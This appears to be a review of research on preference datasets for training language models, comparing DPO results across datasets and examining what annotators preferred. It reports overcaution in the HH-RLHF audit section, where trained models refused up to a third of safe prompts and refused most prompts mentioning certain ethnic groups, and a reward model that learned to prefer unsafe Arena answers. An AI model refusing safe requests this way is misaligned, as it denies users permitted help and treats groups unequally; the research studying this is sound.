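The code dataset was the best for programming, but it lowered Llama's score on science questions by about ten points. Qwen's science score rose slightly, from 59.2 to 59.6, and its programming score reached 84.5, the highest with any dataset. This difference between the models explains most of the change in rank. It is unclear why Llama's science score fell, though a model trained only on code in its last stage of training may well get worse at other things.

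Both models scored highest on school maths when trained on ORPO. Maths makes up 29% of ORPO, compared with 17% of TuluDPO. But on a harder maths benchmark, both models did better with TuluDPO than with ORPO. The researchers think the number of maths examples may matter more than their share. TuluDPO has about 46,000 maths examples, compared with ORPO's 13,000.

Some datasets lowered a model's average score. SmolLM-3, a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 46.61 before DPO, 46.51 after training on HelpSteer and 45.92 after training on the code dataset. Another dataset lowered its average to 45.69, but *When Data is the Algorithm* is inconsistent about which one. The summary of all eight models lists that score under ORPO, whereas the detailed results for SmolLM-3 list it under UltraFeedback. The two tables swap these datasets' averages for all six additional models, so readers can't tell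 whether ORPO or UltraFeedback did better on them.

### How far to trust the ranking

Each combination of model and dataset has a single score without error bars, so it is hard to know which differences are real. ORPO, UltraFeedback and the code dataset score within about 0.4 points of one another on Qwen, which is less than the gap between the two matching PPO runs in the 2024 comparison. TuluDPO's first place is much more reliable because it held on eight models, which partly substitutes for repeating the experiment on one.

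Unequal size is a bigger problem. TuluDPO has about 25 times as many pairs as HelpSteer, and although the settings were the same for every dataset, a larger dataset still means more training. Size can't explain everything, since ORPO beat UltraFeedback on Llama and Qwen with fewer pairs. But these results don't show whether 10,681 pairs from TuluDPO would beat HelpSteer. Shen and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest that the answer could vary with the model and the test. The ranking can help a developer choose a dataset to use in full, but it is much less useful for deciding what kind of data to collect.

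TuluDPO and ORPO also contain data from UltraFeedback. TuluDPO combines this data with a great deal of other data, so its win over UltraFeedback is less surprising than a win by an unrelated dataset would be.

HelpSteer may have done worse because the researchers made its preference pairs using the mean of the annotators' scores. If that mean includes all five qualities the annotators rated, among them complexity and verbosity, a long and complicated response could be preferred without being more helpful. Ivison and colleagues left verbosity out of their average when they used the first HelpSteer.

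The choice of benchmarks probably hurt HelpSteer too. Nine of the 14 test knowledge, reasoning or common sense, and none tests safety or uses a judge to decide which answer a user would prefer. The 2024 comparison suggests that preference data has little effect on what a model knows. UltraFeedback raised the average by 4.2 points in that comparison and by only 1.3 points on Llama in this one. The models also differed, so the tests may not account for the whole change. Still, a low score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well HelpSteer teaches a chatbot to be helpful in conversation.

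### A second opinion on every pair

The researchers also examined the individual preference pairs in each dataset. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to label each prompt with one of 12 task types, a difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard" and a quality from "very poor" to "excellent".

Requests for information were the largest group in all four general datasets, from 38% of ORPO and TuluDPO to 51% of HelpSteer. More than three quarters of the prompts in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and the code dataset were rated good or excellent. In HelpSteer, 35% were rated average or worse, often because the user left out context or didn't make clear what they wanted. Real users write prompts like that, so a low rating isn't necessarily a reason to discard a prompt.

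The researchers checked the preferences with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They used it to score both responses in every pair and counted how often the chosen response scored higher. This happened in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Agreement was higher for the code dataset, probably because a program with a bug is easier to recognize than a slightly worse piece of advice.

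This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes mistakes and in many pairs either response could reasonably win. GPT-4 sometimes gave two UltraFeedback responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. UltraFeedback's developers found that people agreed with its labels only 59–68% of the time.

FsfairX was also not an independent judge of every dataset, because its developers had trained it on HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback, and so probably on some of the pairs in TuluDPO and ORPO. This overlap should have increased its agreement with UltraFeedback, TuluDPO and ORPO compared with HelpSteer. Yet its scores still contradicted about a quarter of UltraFeedback's labels. Unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain that, which suggests that many of the labels are inconsistent or nearly arbitrary.

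As a check, the researchers scored TuluDPO and ORPO with one of Skywork's reward models. The score differences had a similar distribution to FsfairX's, though with more extreme values in both directions. This is weak support for FsfairX, because two reward models could produce similar distributions and still disagree about individual pairs.

Removing the disputed pairs and training again is a better test. This raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets on both Llama and Qwen, even though each dataset became smaller.

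| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Some of these gains are small enough to be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten results improved. The disputed pairs were evidently less useful for DPO than the rest, whether or not their labels were wrong. After this cleaning, UltraFeedback and ORPO were almost tied on both models, another sign that the order in the middle of the ranking could easily change.

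### UltraMix

The researchers used these labels and scores to build a new dataset, UltraMix, out of the five old ones. They did it in stages:

1. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was harder than "very easy", and only if FsfairX preferred the chosen response.
2. They dropped the quarter of each general dataset whose chosen responses had the lowest scores. For the code dataset they kept only the top fifth, so that code wouldn't dominate.
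3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added about 17,000 pairs, mainly maths and code.
5. They added about 3,000 requests for information and reasoning problems, and accepted prompts of average quality to get them.

The researchers added the last two steps because the version with 170,000 pairs barely beat TuluDPO on Llama and was worse at programming and following instructions on both models. They concluded that strict filtering had removed too many useful examples of everyday requests.

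| Dataset | Pairs | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Training Llama on the final version took about 8 GPU hours, compared with 11 for TuluDPO.

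The researchers tested a first version of UltraMix on the 14 benchmarks, saw where it was weak, changed the recipe and tested it again on the same 14. This gave UltraMix an advantage over the five original datasets, and some of its final improvement may be specific to those benchmarks. The results from six additional models make it less likely that the recipe suits only Llama and Qwen, but the researchers tested them on the same benchmarks. A stronger check would use benchmarks that were not used to design the recipe.

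UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which is another possible leak, but this probably doesn't explain why UltraMix's largest gain over TuluDPO on Llama was on that benchmark (from 56.8 to 63.3). TuluDPO also includes UltraFeedback, which supplies only about 4% of UltraMix. And when Ivison and colleagues trained a model solely on 811 UltraFeedback pairs with TruthfulQA prompts, its truthfulness score fell slightly.

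About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is largely a cleaned-up TuluDPO with some additions. Simply removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO raised the Llama score to 54.94, nearly half of UltraMix's gain. Applying the same filter to all five datasets together and skipping the other steps gave only 51.74, worse than unfiltered TuluDPO. The researchers take this as evidence that the steps depend on one another. It may also mean that adding the weaker datasets lowers the score unless the other filters remove most of their pairs.

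The effect of the last 3,000 pairs is also uncertain. They appear to have raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, a surprisingly large gain for so few examples. But the published proportions imply that the final version also has about 12,000 more pairs from TuluDPO than the second version and about 9,000 fewer from UltraFeedback. Another round of removing duplicates could have caused this swap, since the recipe keeps whichever copy of a prompt has the higher-scoring response. If so, the gain came from a much larger change than adding 3,000 everyday requests.

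The researchers published UltraMix on Hugging Face and added new versions of all five original datasets that include their labels. They later added a labeled version of HelpSteer3, bringing the total to seven new datasets.

### Newer data and methods

HelpSteer3 is the only dataset from 2025 in either comparison. *When Data is the Algorithm* trained Llama and Qwen on HelpSteer3's single-turn conversations and reported results on two groups of six benchmarks, neither of which includes the programming tests.

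| Dataset | Llama, first group | Llama, second group | Qwen, first group | Qwen, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 66.30 | 40.66 | 66.73 | 48.53 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.33 | 38.22 | 66.19 | 47.70 |
| HelpSteer3 | 63.46 | 39.21 | 65.74 | 47.44 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.04 | 37.64 | 64.90 | 46.10 |

HelpSteer3 beat HelpSteer2 in all four columns and came close to UltraFeedback, but scored below TuluDPO. The researchers trained on HelpSteer3 with the settings its developers recommend, so the comparison with the other three datasets isn't quite fair.

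Other recent work studies how to choose or construct good pairs rather than ranking whole datasets. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data* (2026), also from ICLR, reports better results from selected parts of preference datasets than from larger amounts of data. In *Research in the Wild*, a July lecture, Geng and Lambert (2026) date the UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 work to 2023 and 2024, then discuss a question from early 2025 about what a model learns from paired data. In their example, DPO on weak training data raised a model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

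## Do the datasets teach the same preferences?

The datasets only partly teach the same preferences. People who label preference data generally choose direct, well-formatted answers, but their preferences on refusals, jokes and tone differ between datasets. For instance, visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF tended to prefer a refusal if the request was violent or illegal.

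Benchmark averages hide such differences, because two datasets can raise a chatbot's score by the same amount while changing its behaviour in opposite ways. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead examined the contents of seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tülu 3 mixture and a set of Reddit votes from the Stanford Human Preferences project. Most of their analysis concerns the first four and the Reddit votes.

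The comparison excludes non-English conversations and questions with a correct answer, such as maths and code. The results are therefore about style, tone and values, not how well annotators recognize a right answer.

### From pairs of responses to a list of preferences

Earlier studies mostly picked a few traits, such as length or politeness, and checked whether annotators liked them. Movva and colleagues wanted to find traits that nobody had thought to look for. They repeated the same procedure for each dataset:

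1. They turned each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtracted the numbers for response B from those for response A. The result captures how the two responses differ, but no person could read it.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from only 32 features. About four of the 32 are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
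3. They showed a language model, GPT-5, five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and asked what distinguished the responses. A typical answer is "uses emojis". They collected five such descriptions per feature, tested each on 300 other pairs and kept the best one if it matched the feature's values better than chance.
4. They estimated how each feature relates to the annotators' choices.

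The last step is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The formula includes length because annotators often favour longer answers. Without the length term, annotators could appear to prefer answers with many examples only because those answers are longer.

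On average, 19.6 of a dataset's 32 features got a description that passed the test. But the descriptions fit the features only loosely. When a model was given only the description, its judgements had an average correlation of 0.33 with the feature's values. Movva and colleagues advise reading actual pairs before acting on a description.

They report β as a change in win rate, meaning how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, compared with when it has less. If a refusal lowers the win rate by 31 points and the responses are otherwise evenly matched, the refusal wins about 34% of the time. (A formula in the paper's appendix implies a gap twice as wide. But then the annotators of Community Alignment would choose lists over paragraphs about 98% of the time, which is impossible if 18% of them lean towards paragraphs, as the paper estimates.)

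### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call the ways in which paired responses differ a dataset's measurable preferences. Its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response annotators chose. If all the replies to a grieving user are secular, for instance, a preference for religious replies isn't measurable, so the labels can't show which annotators have it.

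Only the first three steps are needed to find the measurable preferences, and they don't use labels, so a developer can check whether a set of responses varies in the right ways before paying anyone to judge it.

According to Movva and colleagues, annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies. For example, one response might recommend luxury travel and another budget travel, or one might be optimistic and another critical.

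The likely reason is that PRISM's developers got responses independently from a pool of models, while Community Alignment's developers instructed one model to vary the values in its responses. The datasets also record different amounts of detail. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, PRISM's ratings show how much a participant preferred one response to another, while Community Alignment doesn't show how annotators would have ranked the three responses they didn't pick.

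Making a model's writing more random does not replace deliberately varying its responses. When Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less predictable, the range of values in the responses did not consistently widen. Smitha Milli worked on both Community Alignment and the comparison with PRISM, so the comparison isn't entirely independent, though it doesn't rank the two datasets.

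Asking for diverse values also had a side effect in Community Alignment, where responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and a response recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. But a reward model could learn to give responses about sustainability lower scores even when a user asks about it.

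### Where annotators agree and disagree

Across the datasets, annotators consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, directness raised the win rate by 36 points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset, and the table lists some of the main ones.

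| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
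| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
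| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |

Some of these preferences conflict. Community Alignment's annotators wanted practical steps, while Reddit users gave more votes to anecdotes and encouragement. On controversial topics, PRISM's participants disliked responses that took a firm side and disliked those that wouldn't take any position even more, so they seem to have wanted something in between.

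The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each dataset's features come from its own autoencoder. So Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had one language model look for all of them in 10,000 pairs from each of the five main datasets. The preferences in Chatbot Arena and Reddit often matched each other and differed from those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in Arena and Reddit, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, which had the largest negative effect of the 12 features in PRISM. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators didn't.

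These results are all correlations. The regression can't show that Arena's visitors voted for a response because of its headings, since the models that use many headings may also write better answers. But a reward model can learn to reward headings as long as they predict the vote, even if they didn't cause it.

### How much do the features explain?

To see how much the 32 features leave out, Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B predicted the annotators' choices. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives response A a higher score in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

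| Dataset | AUC of features | AUC of reward model | Share of reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features therefore give a fairly complete account of what a reward model can learn from Arena's subjective questions, but a poor account of what it can learn from HH-RLHF. An earlier abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, applied the same approach to six datasets and found that 5–10 features explained much of what the embeddings could predict.

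The written explanations in Community Alignment allow another check. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Many of the matches could therefore be coincidence, but not all.

### Changing a thousand Arena votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether they could use the refusal feature to repair a dataset. They found the Arena pairs in which the feature was most active, where typically one response refused a toxic request and the other complied. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a new reward model.

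Accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as 37%. The original model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The new model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Accuracy on the other subjects, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. These results fit Ivison and colleagues' earlier finding that DPO on Arena votes made a chatbot much less safe, and they show that particular pairs caused at least part of the problem.

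The same 1,000 votes also affect Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. After the swap, 16 of 30 models' ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

However, swapping a label is a decision about what the model should do, not just a correction. Some requests in the published examples are for plainly objectionable sexual content, but another is for a fictional interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, which some developers would want a chatbot to write.

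### The audit of HH-RLHF

Chehbouni and colleagues looked much more closely at one dataset, HH-RLHF, which has two parts with different rules. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful of two responses, based only on harm. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm, hoping to get more varied data.

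The crowdworkers interpreted the task in very different ways. Some prompts are about violent crime, while others are innocuous, such as a question about what you would write with alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each prompt is, so all prompts count equally in training.

The auditors then read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 harmless conversations and judged the chosen responses:

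- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model had misunderstood, repeated the question or written nonsense.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

The auditors judged the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so another team might classify some differently. But the acceptable share is so small that this would hardly change the overall result.

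A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so these figures don't mean that 88% of the labels are wrong. The danger is greater if developers treat the chosen responses as good examples to copy.

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models with little previous safety training. One version of each model was trained on only the helpful part of HH-RLHF, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset without any prompts that contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". In each cell below, the first number is how often the model refused safe prompts and the second is how often it refused unsafe ones.

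| Training data | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 1.4% | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Full dataset | 33.7% / 61.2% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 26.0% / 62.5% |
| Without identity terms | 23.2% / 49.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The harmless part clearly taught the models to refuse, but not always appropriately. GPT-2 refused a third of the safe prompts. It also learned to sound confused, as many of the chosen responses do. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone, and some of the apologies were for not understanding the question.

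Refusals also depended on whom a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Chehbouni and colleagues link this to the data, where "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part and "young" and "old" in the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request.

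GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts when trained on the filtered dataset, which lacks the identity terms. This result supports the explanation for those two models, but it is not conclusive, because both also refused fewer unsafe prompts. Filtering may have removed some of the general training in refusal along with the link between refusal and particular groups.

The auditors also fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses before using DPO. This trained the models directly on those confused replies, so the apologies may come more from that stage than from the comparisons. A reward model trained on the same pairs might be less affected.

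Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 citing papers and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually treating some loss of helpfulness as necessary for a safe model. They argue that poor data and oversimplified goals cause part of this trade-off. Their counts make that plausible, since a model that learns harmlessness from replies that failed to answer will become less helpful.

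The audit may also explain why 32 features describe HH-RLHF so poorly. Across the dataset, annotators disliked deflection, but in the harmless part they often preferred a confused non-answer to a harmful one. Their preference for deflection therefore depends on the prompt, while the features describe only the responses. In a separate test, Movva and colleagues let the effect of a response vary with the prompt, and the AUC of their predictions for HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. That fits the explanation but closes only a small part of the gap.

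### Other ways to compare content

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) takes the more traditional approach of starting with a list of traits. The free tool uses a language model to decide which response in a pair is, say, more polite or more confident, then compares these decisions with the annotators' choices. It gives each trait a "strength" between −1 and 1, which is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on that trait.

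On Chatbot Arena, the traits that annotators favoured most were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Refusals scored only −0.05, despite the 31-point drop in win rate, because few pairs contain a refusal and strength gives little weight to uncommon traits. A developer who looked only at the top of the list could therefore miss a serious safety problem.

Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's participants and Arena's visitors both favoured longer, more confident and more accurate responses, but PRISM's participants preferred politer and less casual language. Two quite different methods thus give the same result, that the datasets differ in the tone people preferred.

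They also analysed MultiPref, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. All three favoured longer responses, experts least strongly (0.30–0.32), followed by non-experts (0.37) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). Other traits followed a similar pattern, with the type of annotator changing the strength of a preference but rarely its direction.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, asks a language model to propose the principles behind a dataset's labels. Movva and colleagues compared its top ten findings on each of five datasets with those from their own method. Their method produced 43 statistically significant predictors out of 50, and the earlier one produced 28. The earlier method missed the preference for unsafe answers on Arena, but it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when a single regression included both sets of predictors.

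*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) scored 13 fixed factors, such as length, fluency and the number of facts, on three of the older datasets. People's priorities depended on the task. In summaries, they cared most about matching the intent and formality of the original, and they disliked words that weren't in it. But when language models were asked to write summaries of varying quality, they put more new words in the ones meant to be better.

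Audits of a dataset's values don't always measure the preferences it teaches. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted text from HH-RLHF, WebGPT and a set of GPT-4 answers into seven categories of human values. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the largest category in all three, at 78% of WebGPT and 34% of HH-RLHF. Justice and rights was the smallest, at 1.8% of HH-RLHF and less than 0.2% of each of the others.

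These figures describe what the conversations are about, not what annotators preferred. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected texts had almost identical results, with 33.8% and 33.7% in the largest category. Both texts in a pair begin with the same conversation, and the classifier handled at most 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so it may often have missed the part that differs. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only one of the two answers, regardless of which one annotators preferred. Their results can help identify missing subjects, but can't show whether two datasets teach conflicting preferences.

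### What happens in a mixture

Developers often combine preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model unpredictably. By a rough calculation from their figures, when two responses are otherwise evenly matched, a refusal wins about 34% of the time on Arena, while refusing a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF. If a mixture had equal numbers of such pairs from each dataset, refusals would win about 46% of the time, and a reward model would score them slightly below compliance. HH-RLHF would have to supply roughly 70% of the pairs for refusals to win more often than they lose. A developer who chose the proportions for some other reason would unintentionally determine whether the reward model favors refusal.

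The calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. In practice it might use differences in HH-RLHF's prompts to learn both rules. Movva and colleagues didn't train a model on a mixture, so their warning is untested. Mixing doesn't always ruin a dataset, since the Tülu 3 mixture came first in the largest comparison from 2025. But most of its labels came from language models, which may be more consistent than several groups of people with different instructions.

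*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem, in which users with different goals also ask different questions. In HH-RLHF, for example, people looking for helpful answers asked about cooking and holidays, while people testing for harm asked about crime. The data therefore contains little evidence of what the first group would have wanted from an answer about crime. One remedy in the study is to give the reward model a label for the user's goal along with each response. Developers training on a mixture of datasets could similarly give the model the name of each response's source dataset or that dataset's labelling instructions.

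### Are the differences errors?

The datasets don't necessarily teach the same preferences. Reddit users vote partly for entertainment, so a joke can deserve its votes there and still be a bad reply to someone who needs medical advice. Unlike Arena's visitors, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had instructions to penalize harm. Both sets of labels may accurately record what the labelers wanted or were asked to do. If so, a conflict between datasets is a reason to choose the one that suits the product, and correcting the labels would destroy information.

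Differences within a single dataset support this reply. In Community Alignment, cultural or spiritual reflections affected annotators' choices differently depending on their politics, and lists affected them differently depending on age, gender and education. These annotators worked under the same rules, so their tastes probably do differ.

The reply doesn't cover every case. The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment seems to come from irrelevant responses, and hardly anyone would want a chatbot to learn it. A developer also isn't obliged to provide toxic answers just because Arena's visitors sincerely wanted them.

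*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that some labels may not record a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and annotators usually have to give an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

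Annotators can also mean different things by the same word. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer can train separate reward models or personalize one if two datasets conflict because people want different things, but if the annotators only understood "helpful" differently, it is better to rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again.

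## Which ingredient of a dataset makes the difference?

The responses seem to matter most, at least for DPO. In experiments that changed one ingredient of a dataset and held the rest fixed, DPO generally worked best when the chosen response was good and the rejected one clearly worse. The method of collecting labels mattered less. Fewer such experiments have tested reward models. Pairs that are excellent for DPO can be poor for training a reward model.

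Rankings of whole datasets can't settle this, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labels all at once.

### Labels and prompts

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the labels, prompts and response pairs separately. The researchers started from Tülu 3 8B before its preference tuning. Seventeen open models, including this one, answered prompts from ShareGPT, and Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers from 0 to 9. Each experiment then trained the starting model with DPO on 30,000 pairs and tested the result on chat, reasoning, maths and code.

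They first compared six ways of asking Llama for scores. The simplest showed it one response at a time, while the others showed it two together. Some of these also added scoring guidelines, a request for an explanation, or a checklist written for the particular prompt.

| What the annotator model saw or did | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| *Model before DPO* | 34.03 |
| One response | 43.45 |
| Two responses | 41.47 |
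| Two responses, guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two responses, explanation | 41.75 |
| Two responses, guidelines and explanation | 41.23 |
| Two responses, guidelines, explanation and checklist | 40.33 |

The simplest method also performed best when Qwen 2.5 72B did the scoring and when the prompts came from UltraFeedback. But even the worst method gained 6.3 points over no DPO, and the best was only 3.1 points ahead of the worst.

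A single score also worked better than the average of five, by 1.9 points, which is surprising because averaging usually reduces noise. He and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the five scores. Another possible reason is that whole-number scores often tie, which produces no preference pair, while averaging turns many ties into tiny differences and so may add uninformative pairs.

To select prompts, the researchers had five models answer each one and measured how much the scores varied. Prompts with low variance worked best, with gains of 3.7 and 4.6 points on two chat benchmarks. They also beat prompts that two language models rated top quality by an average of 2.2 points. Low variance may partly be a sign of good answers, because scores can't vary much if they are all close to the maximum of 9. Using conversations with several turns instead of single questions helped only on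 the second turn of one chat benchmark.

### Building the pairs

The differences were larger when He and colleagues changed how they paired the responses.

| What they varied | Best setting | Lead over other settings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores | 2 or 3 | 1.3 over a gap of 1, 5.4 over a gap of 4 or more |
| Score of the chosen response | 8 or 9 | 9.4 over a score of 6 or less |
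| Source of the responses | One on-policy, one from another model | 2.6 over both on-policy, 1.4 over neither |

They kept the mix of score gaps the same when testing the effect of the chosen response's score, so the gap does not explain why a pair scored 9 and 7 was more useful than one scored 3 and 1.

The on-policy responses came from Tülu 3. In the best setting, every pair had one on-policy response, which won in only some of the pairs. He et al. then kept this mix but made the same type of response win every time. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

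| On-policy response | Average |
|---|---|
| Sometimes chosen, sometimes rejected | 29.39 |
| Always chosen | 23.37 |
| Always rejected | 15.88 |
| *Model before DPO* | 16.87 |

When its own responses always lost, the model ended up worse than before training. He and colleagues suspect that in both one-sided cases, the model learned through DPO to tell responses apart by style instead of quality. If one model's responses always win or always lose, its style is enough to predict the labels.

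A formula from Pan and colleagues suggests why rejecting the model's own responses is so harmful. Suppose chosen responses follow a distribution π_w and rejected ones an independent distribution π_l. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

He and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If the rejected responses come from the starting model, π_l is roughly π_ref, and the right-hand side becomes π_w to the power of 10 divided by π_ref to the power of 9. If two responses are equally common among the chosen ones, but the starting model is twice as likely to write the first, the ideal policy would write the first 512 times less often than the second. Real training stops well short of that, but it pushes the model away from its natural way of writing.

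### The combined recipe

He and colleagues finally combined the best settings, adding them in stages and using 14,000 pairs each time.

| Step | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Model before DPO* | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| Score one response at a time | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Moderate gaps | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| High-scoring chosen responses | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| One on-policy response per pair | 44.61 | +0.65 |
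| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | +1.07 |

Together, the five changes added 5.3 points to the result with ordinary data. He and colleagues say this "additive improvement" confirms that each ingredient contributes independently, but the table can't show that. The gains between successive steps always add up to the total, even if the ingredients overlap completely. If low-variance prompts had been introduced first, they might have added more than 1.07 points and left less for high-scoring responses to add. To find out, the researchers would have to test the ingredients in other orders and combinations.

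The gains are also much smaller than in the separate experiments, where high-scoring chosen responses added 9.4 points, compared with 1.4 here. One reason is that ordinary data already contains many good responses, so the recipe is measured against a mixture rather than the worst setting.

### Ratings or comparisons?

*AIR* trained no reward models on the data it varied. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tests how one ingredient, the form of the label, affects reward models, and it uses people instead of AI annotators. Nvidia's annotators first gave two responses the usual HelpSteer2 ratings, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The developers could therefore use the same prompts and responses to train one kind of reward model to predict the ratings and another on the comparisons.

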